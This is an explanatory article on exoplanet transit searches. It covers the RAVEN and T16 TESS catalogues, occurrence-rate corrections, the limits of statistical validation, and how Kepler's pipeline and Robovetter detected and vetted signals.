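The 2,170 vetted candidates, which include the 143 validated planets, orbit 2,112 stars. Of these, 875 match entries on the mission's list and 37 match entries on the community list. Another 53 orbit stars on one of the lists but do not match the listed candidate. The other 1,205 orbit stars on neither list, somewhat more than the "nearly 1,000" new candidates in the University of Warwick release.

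The 875 matches include 508 candidates that astronomers had neither confirmed nor ruled out. RAVEN's scores can help them decide which of these to observe first.

The 53 mismatches show what kinds of error remain in the catalogue. Lafarga and colleagues examined the light curves and judged only two of these signals to be likely new candidates. A few others were the listed candidate after all, and most of the rest were harmonics or other repeats of a known signal. The star TOI-5139 appears four times, at its candidate's listed period of 5.95 days and at a third, a quarter and a fifth of that period. TOI-2321.01 has a listed period of 716 days but appears in RAVEN's catalogue at 12.6 days, because RAVEN detected two transits and could only fit them with a period inside its search range.

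Errors like these account for roughly one in 25 of the vetted signals around listed stars. The 1,205 candidates around other stars probably include some too, but those errors are harder to spot because astronomers have no earlier period to compare with.

The group published three smaller sets of signals separately:

- **Single transits.** Four new signals had high scores but only one clear transit each, so their periods are unknown. In two cases another version of the TESS data shows the star brightening at the time of the supposed transit, which suggests a false alarm. The most interesting is TIC 258617228. Other TESS data show a dip of similar depth about 368 days after the first, and possibly part of a third about 736 days after the second. The period could be 368 days or a fraction of that.
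- **Large candidates.** Of the 207 candidates more than eight times as wide as Earth, 196 were on the mission's list, five were on the community list and six were new. Astronomers had already settled the status of 109 of those on the mission's list: 108 were planets and one was a false positive. The group still did not validate the others, since any of them could be a brown dwarf or a very small star.
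- **Extra candidates seen by eye.** While inspecting light curves, the astronomers noticed further transits around eight stars that the search had missed.

Candidates with just two complete transits stayed in the main catalogue, but Lafarga and colleagues advise caution with any that have fewer than three.

### Some of the validated planets

In the table below, TIC numbers come from the mission's star catalogue and TOI numbers come from its list of candidates.

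| Planet | Period (days) | Radius (Earth = 1) | Star's radius (Sun = 1) | Earlier status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC 24750448, inner planet | 3.59 | 2.44 | 0.71 | New |
| TIC 24750448, outer planet | 10.14 | 3.09 | 0.71 | New |
| TIC 18942729 b | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.82 | New |
| TOI-5736 b | 0.65 | 1.52 | 0.58 | Candidate |
| TOI-7008 b | 0.84 | 4.95 | 0.95 | Candidate |

The two planets of TIC 24750448 are between Earth and Neptune in size. Their signals were the second and third strongest in the star's light curve, so a search that kept just the strongest would have missed both. The astronomers checked that the two sets of transits do not overlap. They also fitted both planets together, which gave nearly the same sizes as fitting them separately.

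TIC 18942729 b is an ultra-short-period planet, meaning it orbits its star in about a day or less. It is twice as wide as Earth and dims its star by about 500 parts per million. The astronomers noticed by eye another set of dips in the same light curve, more than three times as deep. These come from a candidate planet 3.6 times as wide as Earth on a 23-day orbit. RAVEN missed this easier-to-spot signal because it searched only for orbits of up to 16 days.

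TOI-7008 b lies in the Neptunian desert. Astronomers find many small planets and a fair number of giants on orbits shorter than about three days, but very few planets about the size of Neptune. Poor detection cannot explain the gap, because planets like TOI-7008 b are among the easier ones to find. It dims its star by about 0.23% and crosses it some 32 times in a single 27-day TESS sector.

*A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (Pagés Navarrete, 2026) attributes the lack of larger planets on orbits under a day to intense starlight, which strips away their gas and leaves a rocky core. Kepler-1520 b, one of the few known desert planets with a shorter orbit than TOI-7008 b, is evaporating.

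The group validated five new planets in the desert. All five were already candidates, four on the mission's list and one on the community list. Four of the five have orbital periods between 2.0 and 2.9 days and are four to seven times as wide as Earth.

The published sizes and periods seem accurate for most of the catalogue. For planets already in the NASA Exoplanet Archive, the group's radii typically agree with the archive's to within 10%, and the periods to about one part in 10,000. However, the group used the same fitting method for every star and assumed a single planet on a circular orbit, so they recommend a separate analysis for anyone interested in a particular system.

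### How common close-in planets are

A list of planets does not show how common planets are, because a transit search misses most of them. To estimate an occurrence rate, astronomers have to correct for the planets that never transit, for those that transit but escape the search, and for the candidates that are not planets. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

planets per star = (candidates × reliability) / (stars × chance of a transit × completeness)

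For a circular orbit, the chance of a transit is the star's radius divided by the planet's distance from it. For a planet orbiting a star like the Sun, the chance is about 5% on a ten-day orbit and 15% on a two-day orbit. Completeness is the share of transiting planets that reach the final list. Astronomers measure it by adding artificial transits to real light curves and counting how many the search finds and the vetting keeps. Reliability is the share of the listed candidates that are real planets.

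Suppose a search of 100,000 stars produces 100 candidates of one kind with ten-day orbits. If 95% of the candidates are real, 5% of such planets transit, and the search finds 40% of those that do, the rate is 95 / (100,000 × 0.05 × 0.4), or about one planet for every 21 stars. Without these corrections, the rate would seem to be one for every 1,000.

Hsu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Occurrence Rates of Planets orbiting FGK Stars*, made these corrections for Kepler, using 79,935 Sun-like stars and 2,525 candidates. F, G and K stars include the Sun and stars somewhat hotter or cooler. They used artificial transits to measure how often Kepler's software both detected a planet and accepted it as a candidate. Even with very strong signals, it did both for only 70% of planets with three transits, compared with 95% of those with 37 or more. A correction that ignored the number of transits would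 therefore underestimate the number of planets on long orbits.

They also used simulations instead of the simple division, because an earlier study by Hsu and colleagues had found that a common version of the division is biased for planets near the detection limit. They guessed a set of occurrence rates, simulated the planets Kepler would have found if the guess were right, and compared the result with the real catalogue. They repeated this many times and kept the guesses that came closest. The simulations included errors in the stars' sizes, which can put a planet in the wrong size group. They therefore estimated the rates for several size groups at once. In tests, estimating each group separately inflated some rates by about 20%.

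For RAVEN, Cui and colleagues did the corresponding study of Sun-like stars. According to the University of Warwick, they found that 9–10% of these stars have a close-in planet, one with an orbit of less than 16 days. Only 0.08% have a planet in the Neptunian desert, which the university describes as the first direct measurement of this figure. A star with two close-in planets counts once in these percentages but twice in the formula above, which counts planets rather than stars.

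The release credits the group's validated planets for these results. Lafarga and colleagues instead recommend using the list of 2,170 vetted candidates for statistics, because visual inspection, which removed ten signals from the validated list, introduced a bias that is hard to correct.

The university reports that the 9–10% figure is consistent with Kepler's result but up to ten times more precise, though it does not specify which Kepler analysis it used for the comparison. The larger sample explains part of the improvement. The random error in a count of planets is roughly the square root of the count, so the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stars. RAVEN searched 28 times as many stars as Hsu and colleagues used, which would make the relative error about five times smaller if everything else were equal.

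If 0.08% of stars have a planet in the desert and 15% of those planets transit, Kepler's 80,000 stars would include about ten transiting desert planets, with a random error of about 30%. RAVEN's 2.26 million stars would include about 270, with an error of about 6%. The real number is lower, because some of the stars are not Sun-like and the search misses some planets. A tenfold improvement in precision would take a hundred times as many planets, so the larger sample probably does not account for all of it. The rest may come from how each study calculated its errors.

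A larger sample does not correct for overestimating the sizes of a whole class of stars, or for underestimating how many false positives the list contains. Hsu and colleagues warned that false alarms could have made their estimate for Earth-sized planets on long orbits too high by a factor of about two.

RAVEN's agreement with Kepler is also not fully independent, because the group based their simulated planets on rates that Hsu and colleagues had derived from Kepler. Astronomers can use tests with artificial planets to find how many real desert planets the classifiers reject as a result, and correct for it. If they used RAVEN's own probabilities to estimate how many candidates are real, that estimate would be harder to correct.

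The results are also weaker for the smallest planets. RAVEN's vetting removed dips shallower than 200 parts per million. Around a star the size of the Sun, this excludes planets less than about 1.5 times as wide as Earth, so the results cover smaller planets only around smaller stars.

In the university's release, Cui said that TESS now equals Kepler for this kind of study and sometimes does better. The numbers support this for close-in planets, but RAVEN's results do not match Kepler's for planets on orbits like Earth's. Even Kepler's data give only a rough estimate of how common such planets are. Hsu and colleagues estimated that there are probably fewer than 0.27 planets per Sun-like star that are 0.75 to 1.5 times Earth's size and have periods of 237 to 500 days.

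### What validation leaves open

Lafarga and colleagues ask other astronomers not to treat planets validated by any method as equivalent to planets with a measured mass. When they published their results, none of the 31 newly detected planets had follow-up observations. Such observations could show that the dip in brightness comes from the target star, and eventually provide a mass.

The main concern is blended light, because a TESS pixel covers about 28 times as much sky as a Kepler pixel and is much more likely to contain a second star. RAVEN accounts for neighbouring stars in the Gaia catalogue and for the probability of a hidden companion, but it does not use high-resolution images of the target. Even if the planet is real, a hidden star can make it look too small. If the two stars are equally bright, the dip is half as deep as it would be without the second star, and a planet orbiting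 the target is 1.4 times as wide as it seems.

In *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation*, Collier, Giacalone and colleagues (2026) used TRICERATOPS to calculate false positive probabilities for 443 TESS candidates, 264 of which had high-resolution images from large ground-based telescopes. An image limits how bright an unseen companion star could be at each distance from the target, which makes a false positive less likely.

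For candidates with images, the group calculated the false positive probability with and without the image. Of the 68 planets that passed with an image, 72% failed without one. The failures included all of those less than 1.7 times as wide as Earth and a third of those more than four times as wide. TOI-1245 b, which is 2.35 times as wide as Earth, had a false positive probability of 0.017% with the image and 7.5% without it, above the 1.5% limit.

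The test shows that, for small planets, validation without images depends heavily on assumptions about how often stars have unseen companions. RAVEN has to make such assumptions for every star. This does not mean that 72% of RAVEN's planets are doubtful, because RAVEN calculates its probabilities differently and most of the planets that failed the test were still very likely to be planets.

Collier and colleagues also validated TOI-5997.01, one of the ten signals that the RAVEN group had held back after inspecting them by eye. Validating it required an image from one of the Gemini telescopes.

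Another of the ten is a signal with a period of 5.35 days from the star TOI-1798, which has a known candidate with a period of 8.02 days. Lafarga and colleagues identify the signal as a harmonic rather than a separate planet, since its period is two thirds of the candidate's and some of the transits coincide. Without the inspection by eye, RAVEN would have validated it as a planet.

Pagés Navarrete, an independent researcher, measured how common blends are among TESS's false positives. The study used signals with periods below 1.5 days that had made the mission's list of planet candidates before astronomers rejected them. For 145 of them, Pagés Navarrete subtracted an image taken during the dips from one taken outside them. The difference contains only the light lost during the dips, so its position shows which star dimmed. In 61 cases, or 42%, the source was more than a pixel away from the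 target. The true share of blends is probably higher, because the method cannot detect closer neighbours.

A program that uses only the folded light curve can misclassify blends like these as planets. Pagés Navarrete trained a simple neural network on artificial signals, and it scored a planet above a catalogued eclipsing binary 97% of the time. When real false positives from the mission's list replaced the binaries, the figure fell to 50%, no better than chance. RAVEN scored above 97% on the same measure with real signals from that list, but it also uses the position of the light, data on the star and more realistic simulations. Pagés Navarrete did not test RAVEN's planets.

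After retraining the network on real false positives, Pagés Navarrete applied it to 435 unresolved candidates. The network scored 49 of them above 0.9, but the position of the light ruled out 29 of those. Of the remaining 20, only TOI-6662 b passed validation, and Collier and colleagues had already validated it independently. The planet is slightly smaller than Earth and orbits its star in seven hours. Pagés Navarrete classes the other 19 as false positives, although two lacked the high-resolution images needed to decide.

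One of the 19, TIC 441736986, has a neighbour 2.2 arcseconds away, about a tenth of a TESS pixel. The neighbour is bright enough to have caused the dip, but the position of the light could not show which star had dimmed. RAVEN also uses the position of the light, so it would have the same problem with such a close pair.

In four other cases, ground-based telescopes showed that the depth of the dip depended strongly on colour. For one star, the depth differed by a factor of forty between green and near-infrared light. A planet blocks nearly the same share of a star's light at every colour, so a difference this large points to a second star. RAVEN cannot make this check from TESS data because TESS measures brightness in only one broad band of colours.

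## Ten thousand candidates around faint TESS stars

The Warwick group searched only stars brighter than magnitude 14. Most of the stars in TESS's images are fainter, and few astronomers had looked for planets around them. In April 2026, a Princeton-led team, Roth and colleagues, published the T16 search, which included stars as faint as magnitude 16. They listed 11,554 planet candidates but did not measure how many are likely to be real.

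### Why astronomers had skipped faint stars

A giant planet dims a star like the Sun by about 1% when it passes in front, so TESS can detect giant planets even around faint stars. Hartman, Bakos and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The T16 Project* that the full-frame images contain more than 100 million stars brighter than magnitude 16 whose brightness TESS can measure to better than 1% in an hour. Several groups had predicted that the data contain tens of thousands of planets around faint stars.

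Astronomers had practical reasons for leaving these stars out. Most groups concentrated on bright stars because confirming a planet around a faint one takes much more telescope time. Searching also takes a lot of computing, and people inspect the signals by eye in the mission's standard vetting. The Quick-Look Pipeline, whose light curves have produced nearly 70% of the candidates on the mission's list, stops at magnitude 13.5, a limit that Lastovka and colleagues attribute to the available computing power.

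The name T16 refers to magnitude 16 in the band of colours that TESS observes. Fainter stars have higher magnitudes, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness:

brightness ratio = 100^(difference in magnitude / 5)

A star of magnitude 16 is therefore ten times fainter than one of magnitude 13.5, and about 10,000 times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye, as Bad Astronomy's *Astronomers find over ten thousand potential new exoplanets* (2026) explains. Other reports misread the magnitude of 16. Eos' *Astronomers Find 10,000 Potential New Exoplanets* and Universe Today's *The Planet Haul That Changes Everything* describe the stars as 16 times fainter than usual, which would be a difference of three magnitudes. Live Science's *Scientists identify 10,000 'impossible' exoplanet candidates* says they are up to 16 magnitudes dimmer than the normal limit,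 which would make them about 2.5 million times fainter.

### 83.7 million light curves of 54 million stars

The reports also differ on the number of stars. Live Science, Universe Today and EarthSky's *Over 10,000 new exoplanet candidates revealed!* put it above 80 million, while Eos and Bad Astronomy give 54 million. The higher figure, 83,717,159, is the number of light curves. The project made a separate light curve for each sector in which TESS observed a star, so stars in overlapping sectors have more than one. Roth and colleagues count 54,401,549 stars, or about 1.5 light curves per star. Hartman and colleagues, who made the light curves, give 56,401,549, which differs by a single digit, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

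The data come from TESS's first year, when it observed 13 sectors covering about half the sky. For each detector in each sector, the astronomers combined about 50 images into a clean reference image. They blurred the reference to match each image, then subtracted it from that image, which removed everything that had stayed constant. They measured the remaining change at each star's position and compared it with the star's normal brightness, which they estimated from the Gaia catalogue.

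This method works well in crowded parts of the sky, because steady light from neighbouring stars does not make a transit look shallower. But when a very close neighbour's light blends with the target's, dimming of the neighbour can look like a transit of the target. If the neighbour is ten times as bright as the target and dims by 0.1%, the lost light equals 1% of the target's, so the target seems to have a planet the size of Jupiter. Faint stars are more likely to have a brighter neighbour.

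The group removed instrumental drifts in two steps. They first subtracted a smooth curve and any changes that tracked the star's position on the detector or the detector's temperature. Then they fitted each light curve with a mixture of 200 others from the same detector and subtracted the fit, since instrument faults affect many stars at once. This processing also makes real transits slightly shallower. Hartman and colleagues found that the dips of known candidates were typically 91% as deep as the published values, which would make a planet look about 5% too small.

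### What the software did and what people did

Roth and colleagues call their search semi-automated. Software reduced the 83.7 million light curves to about 50,000 signals, and people inspected those.

| Step | Method |
|---|---|
| Find repeating dips with periods of 0.5 to 27 days | Conventional search program |
| Sort signals into transits, eclipsing binaries and neither | Machine learning |
| Remove blends, weak signals, instrument errors and objects too large to be planets | Fixed rules |
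| Remove signals that a person would probably reject | Machine learning, trained on about 4,500 human decisions |
| Inspect the remaining signals | People |
| Remove known eclipsing binaries | Comparison with catalogues |

The machine learning uses random forests. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, with each tree trained on a random selection of the examples and measurements. This method differs from the neural network that Bad Astronomy describes.

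For the first sorting, the group trained one forest mainly on brighter stars and another on stars fainter than magnitude 14.5. The search had recovered only 91 light curves of listed candidates around faint stars, so the group added 8,517 artificial transits to the training examples. In tests on examples held back from training, the faint-star forest recognised 93% of transits and the other forest 87%. About 99% of the faint-star forest's transits were artificial, so its higher score does not show that it is better at finding real planets.

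The later forest, trained to imitate human decisions, removed about half of the false positives in a test and kept 98% of the signals that people had accepted. The group did not use it on signals with a single transit.

The last two steps cut the roughly 50,000 remaining signals to 13,880, which came from 11,554 distinct sources because some stars appeared in more than one sector. At least one person looked at each candidate, but Roth and colleagues say there were too many for a very thorough inspection. They warn that the list may contain more eclipsing binaries than usual and urge other astronomers to check the published plots before observing a candidate.

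### The candidates

| Status | Candidates |
|---|---|
| New, with at least two transits | 10,091 |
| New, with a single transit | 411 |
| Already on the mission's list | 928 |
| Already on the community list | 124 |
| Total | 11,554 |

The group did not try to work out orbits for the 411 single-transit candidates, and the widely reported total of 10,091 leaves them out.

By size, 97.7% of the candidates are gas giants, and only 11 may be rocky planets somewhat larger than Earth. A search of faint stars favours large planets because small dips in starlight disappear in the noise. The most common orbital period is about 3.5 days.

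About 70% of the candidates orbit stars fainter than magnitude 13.5. Other programs had already searched the brighter stars, and the mission's software had detected the vast majority of the 3,338 candidates around them. Yet 2,479 of the 3,338 are not on the mission's list. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that other astronomers may have passed over some of these because of later TESS data or follow-up observations, which the team did not use.

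The search used only about 15% of the available TESS data. The team told Carpineti that they are now working on the second year of data and combining observations from different times, which should reveal smaller planets and planets with longer orbits.

### One confirmed planet

The group confirmed one planet, the hot Jupiter around the star TIC 183374187, with seven radial velocity measurements from the Planet Finder Spectrograph on the 6.5-metre Magellan Clay telescope. The star moves back and forth at up to 74 ± 25 metres per second, which gives the planet a mass of 0.56 ± 0.19 times Jupiter's. Even the smallest star in the same orbit would move TIC 183374187 at roughly 10 kilometres per second, so the orbiting object is not a star.

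The astronomers also tested whether a blended eclipsing binary could explain the dips, but a planet fitted the data much better. The planet orbits every 5.06 days, is about 1.25 times as wide as Jupiter, and is about a third as dense as water. Its star is about 12 billion years old and 4,000 light-years away.

### How many of the others are real

Roth and colleagues do not estimate the false positive rate, and they state that this confirmation does not constrain it. Even if 90% of the candidates were false positives, one picked at random would have a 10% chance of being a planet. The group instead chose a star with a promising light curve.

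Several reports were more confident. EarthSky and the astronomer Phil Plait, writing in Bad Astronomy, expected most of the candidates to turn out to be real. Eos agreed, partly because it mistakenly reported that every candidate had shown at least three transits. The group did not require three. The list includes periods of up to 27 days, and a planet with an orbit longer than 13.5 days cannot transit three times in a 27-day light curve.

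The previously known candidates provide a rough check on the false-positive rate. Astronomers had settled the status of 245 of the 928 on the mission's list, confirming 169 as planets and rejecting 76 (31%) as false positives. The equivalent rate for RAVEN's vetted candidates was about 2%. T16's new candidates could have a rate higher than 31%, because most of the known ones orbit brighter stars and had already passed the mission's vetting.

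An independent search gave a much less favourable result. Lastovka and colleagues looked for planets around stars down to magnitude 16 in three small areas of sky, using data from more sectors. One area contained 263 T16 candidates, and their search detected 206 of these signals. They judged them with LEO-Vetter, an automated program that accepts a signal only if it passes every test:

| LEO-Vetter's verdict | T16 candidates |
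|---|---|
| False alarm | 89 |
| False positive | 83 |
| False positive from a neighbouring star | 11 |
| Planet candidate | 23 |

Only 11% passed, but the other 89% may include real planets, because such a strict program probably rejects some. Lastovka and colleagues conclude only that their search is much more conservative than T16.

False positives are very common in this kind of data before vetting. Luca Cacciapuoti, who led a study in which volunteers checked TESS candidates, expected five false positives for every true planet candidate in the full-frame images, according to NASA's *Planet Patrollers Turn In 144 Imposter Planets*. T16's vetting must have lowered that ratio, but nobody has measured by how much. The two checks suggest that anywhere from about a tenth to two thirds of the candidates could be planets, so there is little basis for saying that most are.

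### The cost of following up faint stars

More radial velocity measurements would settle the question, but they take a long time for faint stars because halving the error requires four times as much light. Roth and colleagues calculate that a Jupiter-mass planet on a ten-day orbit around a Sun-like star of magnitude 16 would need about 47 minutes of exposure for each useful measurement. A planet of ten Earth masses pulls on its star about 1/32 as strongly, so it would need about 1,000 times as long, or some 800 hours per measurement.

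The group suggest a quicker test for eclipsing binaries. A companion star moves its host star so much that two velocity measurements accurate to one kilometre per second are often enough to reveal it. Testing all 11,143 candidates with more than one transit would take about 11 hours of exposure in total. The group call that a strict lower bound because it leaves out the time to point the telescope and read out the data. If each observation took five minutes in all, the programme would need more than 1,800 hours, or roughly 200 nights.

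Nearly all the candidates are giants, so statistical validation is unlikely to help much. The group therefore recommend starting with the most informative targets, such as giant planets around very small stars, because how such planets form is hard to explain.

### Choosing targets and counting planets

A long list with many errors is still useful for choosing what to observe. Astronomers check each target anyway, so a wrong entry only wastes some telescope time. To work out how common planets are, they need to know the list's completeness and reliability, and the T16 group have measured neither.

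*NEMESIS* (Feliz, Maldonado Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter catalogue designed for this purpose. The group searched 113,047 M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, within 326 light-years and vetted the detections entirely with LEO-Vetter, which accepted 558. They then rearranged stretches of the light curves so that real transits no longer repeated at regular intervals, and ran the same search and vetting again. From the result, they estimated that 329 of the 558 detections (59%) were false alarms, but only 14 of the 150 strongest were.

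That error rate is high, but the group could correct for it because they had measured it. They also corrected for missed planets and eclipsing stars, and estimated 0.81 ± 0.44 planets per M dwarf with orbits of one to ten days. They treat this as a lower limit because their search finds few planets as small as Earth. Their published list has 262 planet candidates.

Feliz and colleagues argue that astronomers cannot make these corrections for a catalogue vetted by eye, because tests with artificial signals do not reproduce human choices. For T16, such tests would probably need far more computing time than the original search, which took six months. Roth and colleagues think modern graphics processors could make the tests feasible. But people would also have to inspect the artificial transits without knowing they were artificial. The group proposes training a neural network on its past decisions,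 which could replace this inspection.

A population study does not need many candidates. *Exoplanets in ancient stellar populations* (2026) describes a search for planets around stars in the Milky Way's halo, which are old and contain few elements heavier than helium. The astronomers found two hot Jupiter candidates and used only one in their calculations. Because they had tested their search with artificial transits, they could still estimate that about 0.17% of the halo stars born in the Milky Way have a hot Jupiter. For halo stars that came from other galaxies, they estimated that less than 0.56% do.

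The candidate they left out orbits a star with about a tenth of the Sun's proportion of iron. If the planet is confirmed, its star would be the most metal-poor known to host a hot Jupiter. The T16 list includes 737 stars that are even poorer in metals, according to Gaia data, and most of their candidates, like most on the list, are probably gas giants. Either close-in giant planets are much more common around such stars than other searches suggest, or many of these candidates are false positives or orbit stars with inaccurate Gaia measurements. Roth and colleagues are collecting follow-up observations of candidates around metal-poor stars.

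## How Kepler's own search worked and what it could miss

A computer program made the first judgement on most of Kepler's signals, so when software finds a new planet in old telescope data, astronomers may never have looked at the signal before. The Kepler team's final search covered four years of observations of 198,709 stars, and its results appeared in a catalogue called Data Release 25 (DR25). A chain of programs called the Kepler pipeline found repeating dips in starlight, and a separate program, the Robovetter, decided which to list as planet candidates.

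### From pixels to clean light curves

*Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Data* (Twicken, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) describes the search. Kepler recorded the brightness of its stars every 29.4 minutes. About every three months the spacecraft turned by 90 degrees to keep its solar panels facing the Sun, which moved each star onto a different detector. Each star's record is therefore split into up to 17 pieces, called quarters, and the noise can change abruptly from one to the next.

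The pipeline corrects the pixels for detector faults and cosmic rays, then adds up the light in the pixels around each star. Next, it removes drifts that affect many stars at once, such as those from changes in focus or pointing. Finally, it fits and subtracts regular waves in brightness, up to 25 per quarter, because pulsating stars would otherwise trigger many false alarms. Planets on very short orbits also dim their stars at regular intervals, so this last step can weaken or remove transits with periods of less than three days.

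### The matched filter

The search uses a matched filter, which measures how well the data agree with a model of the expected signal, relative to the noise. A star's brightness may vary a lot over days but very little over hours, so the pipeline uses wavelets, short wave-like patterns of different lengths, to split the light curve into fast and slow variations. It measures the noise in each part and gives the noisier parts less weight. A dip lasting a few hours then stands out even if the star slowly brightens and fades by a much larger amount.

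The program tried 14 transit lengths, from 1.5 to 15 hours, and combined the results at many trial periods into a signal-to-noise ratio called the multiple event statistic. A signal needed a ratio above 7.1 and at least three transits to count as a threshold-crossing event. Any two dips fit some period, so a third is needed to test whether they repeat.

### Why the threshold was so high

The Kepler team chose 7.1 so that purely random noise would produce only about one false alarm in the whole mission. The limit had to be high because the search made so many attempts. For each star, the program had to try many periods and, for each period, many possible times for the first transit. A short period leaves few possible starting times but needs very closely spaced trial periods, while a long period does the opposite. The two effects cancel, which gives a simple estimate:

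independent tests per star ≈ (length of record / length of transit) × (longest period / length of transit)

Kepler's record spans 1,420 days, so the longest period that allows three transits is 710 days. For transits lasting ten hours, the formula gives 3,408 × 1,704, or about 5.8 million tests per star. For 200,000 stars the total is about 10¹², or a trillion, the same figure that Twicken and colleagues give. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected number of false alarms is:

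| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm in one test | False alarms in a trillion tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1.3 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 290,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1,000 |
| 7.1 | 1 in 1.6 trillion | 0.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 7.1 to 6 would reveal dips about 15% shallower, but it would also produce roughly 1,600 times as many random false alarms.

Real noise is much worse than this. In the final search, 68,004 stars, about a third of the total, had a signal above 7.1. The pipeline therefore applied three more tests. One measured the dip again, giving less weight to extreme measurements. The other two checked whether the individual transits, and the measurements within them, matched what a planet would produce. After these tests, only 17,230 stars still had a signal. The pipeline then removed the transits it had found and searched these stars again, which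 added 16,802 signals for a total of 34,032.

The previous search had produced only 20,367 signals. The team had loosened the tests hoping to catch more small planets on long orbits, and expected a large share of the extra signals to be false alarms.

### The Robovetter

*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) explains how the Robovetter sorted these signals. The team first set aside 1,498 events created by a software bug. The Robovetter then accepted 4,034 of the remaining 32,534 as planet candidates, including 219 new ones.

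The Robovetter is a set of yes-or-no rules. Astronomers wrote the tests and set the limits by hand, with an automated optimisation as a starting point. The tests check, for example, whether:

- the folded light curve has the shape of a transit;
- the dip is clearly stronger than other variations in the same light curve;
- every second dip is deeper, as happens when two unequal stars eclipse each other;
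- the light comes from a different star;
- another object in Kepler's field varies with the same period.

The program also examines transits one by one and discards those that look like instrument errors. It rejects the signal if fewer than three good transits remain or if their combined strength falls below 7.1. Failing a single test is normally enough for a signal to be rejected. The catalogue labels all rejected signals "false positives", including those that are really false alarms.

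Each signal also has a score between 0 and 1. The team ran the Robovetter 10,000 times with slightly different measurements, and the score is the fraction of runs in which it accepted the signal. A high score means that small measurement errors would rarely change the result, but it is not the probability that the signal is a planet.

### Measuring completeness and reliability

Because no person made the individual decisions, the team could repeat the whole process on artificial data. To measure completeness, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, added the signal of an artificial planet to the pixel data for each of 146,295 stars. The pipeline recovered 45,281 of them (31%). The figure is low because they deliberately made many signals too weak to detect, to find out where detection begins to fail. Of the strong signals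 with at least four transits, the pipeline recovered 95–96% at periods of up to 300 days and 87–91% at the longest periods. The Robovetter then accepted 85.2% of the recovered artificial planets.

To measure reliability, the team needed data with realistic noise but no detectable planets. They made one set by turning the light curves upside down, so that transits became brief brightenings, which the pipeline ignores. They made another by rearranging the data, much as the NEMESIS group later did for TESS, putting the fourth year first and the first year fourth. Nearly anything the pipeline still found had to be a false alarm.

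After removing some unsuitable cases, such as signals from known eclipsing binaries, the team had 28,735 of these simulated false alarms. The Robovetter wrongly accepted 119 and rejected 99.6%. Thompson and colleagues use this rejection rate to estimate the reliability of the real catalogue:

reliability = 1 − (signals rejected / signals accepted) × (1 − rejection rate) / rejection rate

The Robovetter rejected 28,500 signals in the real data and accepted 4,034 as candidates, or about seven rejections for each candidate. With 0.4% of false alarms getting through, the formula gives a reliability of 97%. This figure accounts only for false alarms, so some of that 97% of candidates could still be eclipsing binaries.

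### Why small planets on one-year orbits are the hardest

The overall figures hide a large difference between short and long orbits:

| Signals | Robovetter's completeness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Periods under 100 days | Above 85% | Above 98% |
| Periods of 200–500 days, weak signals, Sun-like stars | 77% | About 50% |

One reason is that a planet with a one-year orbit transits only three or four times in Kepler's data. Before launch, the team expected the brightness of a typical Sun-like star of magnitude 12 to scatter by about 20 parts per million over the length of a transit. A transit like Earth's, which dims the star by 84 parts per million, would then have a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.2, and four transits would reach 8.4, above the threshold. The real scatter was closer to 30 parts per million, mostly because other stars are less steady than the Sun, so four transits reach only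 5.6. Eight would reach 7.9, but a second of Kepler's reaction wheels failed before it could observe that many.

The telescope also produced false signals that resembled planets with orbits about as long as Earth's. Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, trace many of them to a flaw in the electronics that caused faint, drifting patterns on some detectors. Engineers discovered the flaw before launch but judged it too risky and expensive to open the hardware. The patterns changed with temperature, which followed Kepler's 372.5-day orbit around the Sun, so they often looked like a planet with a year slightly longer than Earth's. Cosmic rays caused other false alarms, at periods of 200 to 700 days, by suddenly reducing the sensitivity of individual pixels.

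Reliability falls so far because false alarms heavily outnumber planets here. Among all weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, the Robovetter rejected 98.8% of simulated false alarms. But in the actual data it rejected roughly 50 signals for every one it accepted, so wrongly accepting just 1.2% of false alarms means that about six in ten candidates are false alarms. Reliability is therefore 37%, or about 50% for Sun-like stars alone. These estimates are uncertain. Using only the inverted data gives 24% instead of 37%, and using only the rearranged data gives 51%.

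Stricter rules would remove more noise but also more planets. Thompson and colleagues accepted some "collateral damage", meaning real planets that the Robovetter would reject. Anyone who needs a cleaner list can filter by score. Among weak, long-period signals, keeping only those that score above 0.6 raises reliability to 85%, while completeness stays just above 50%.

### How Kepler's search could miss a planet

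Twicken and colleagues checked the pipeline used in Kepler's final search against 3,402 well-established signals, mostly planet candidates, and it recovered all but eight. One of the eight was KOI-5727.01, a candidate with a period of 65 days. Its signal strength had been above 9 in an earlier Kepler search, but in the final search, with newer software, it reached only 7.04 and missed the threshold by less than 1%. Six others failed extra tests after the program had found the correct period, and the program ran out of time on the last one. Astronomers already knew about these eight, but the search would have missed a similar signal that nobody had seen before. For this reason, some later searches with neural networks looked below the threshold.

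The Robovetter rejected a real planet, Kepler-1649c. The pipeline had detected it, but the Robovetter classified the signal as too weak compared with the noise and gave it a score of 0.374. The planet is 1.06 times as wide as Earth and receives about three quarters as much light. It orbits a small red star every 19.5 days and is about 300 light-years away.

Vanderburg, Rowden and colleagues found the likely cause in *A Habitable-Zone Earth-Sized Planet Rescued from False Positive Status* (2020). The star moves unusually fast across the sky, and the pipeline had chosen its pixels using the star's position in 2000. By the time Kepler observed it, the star had moved half a pixel, and in some quarters it fell at the edge of the chosen pixels or outside them. The scatter in the light curve was almost four times as large in one quarter as in the quarter before.

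Astronomers found the planet while checking the Robovetter's rejections by eye. Over five years they inspected nearly 5,000 objects and agreed with it that nearly 4,000 were false positives or false alarms. When they made a new light curve for Kepler-1649 from better-chosen pixels, the planet's signal easily passed the test it had failed. The star is too faint for a mass measurement, so the planet is validated rather than confirmed. Vanderburg told NASA that the team would have missed it if they had not "looked over the algorithm's work by hand".

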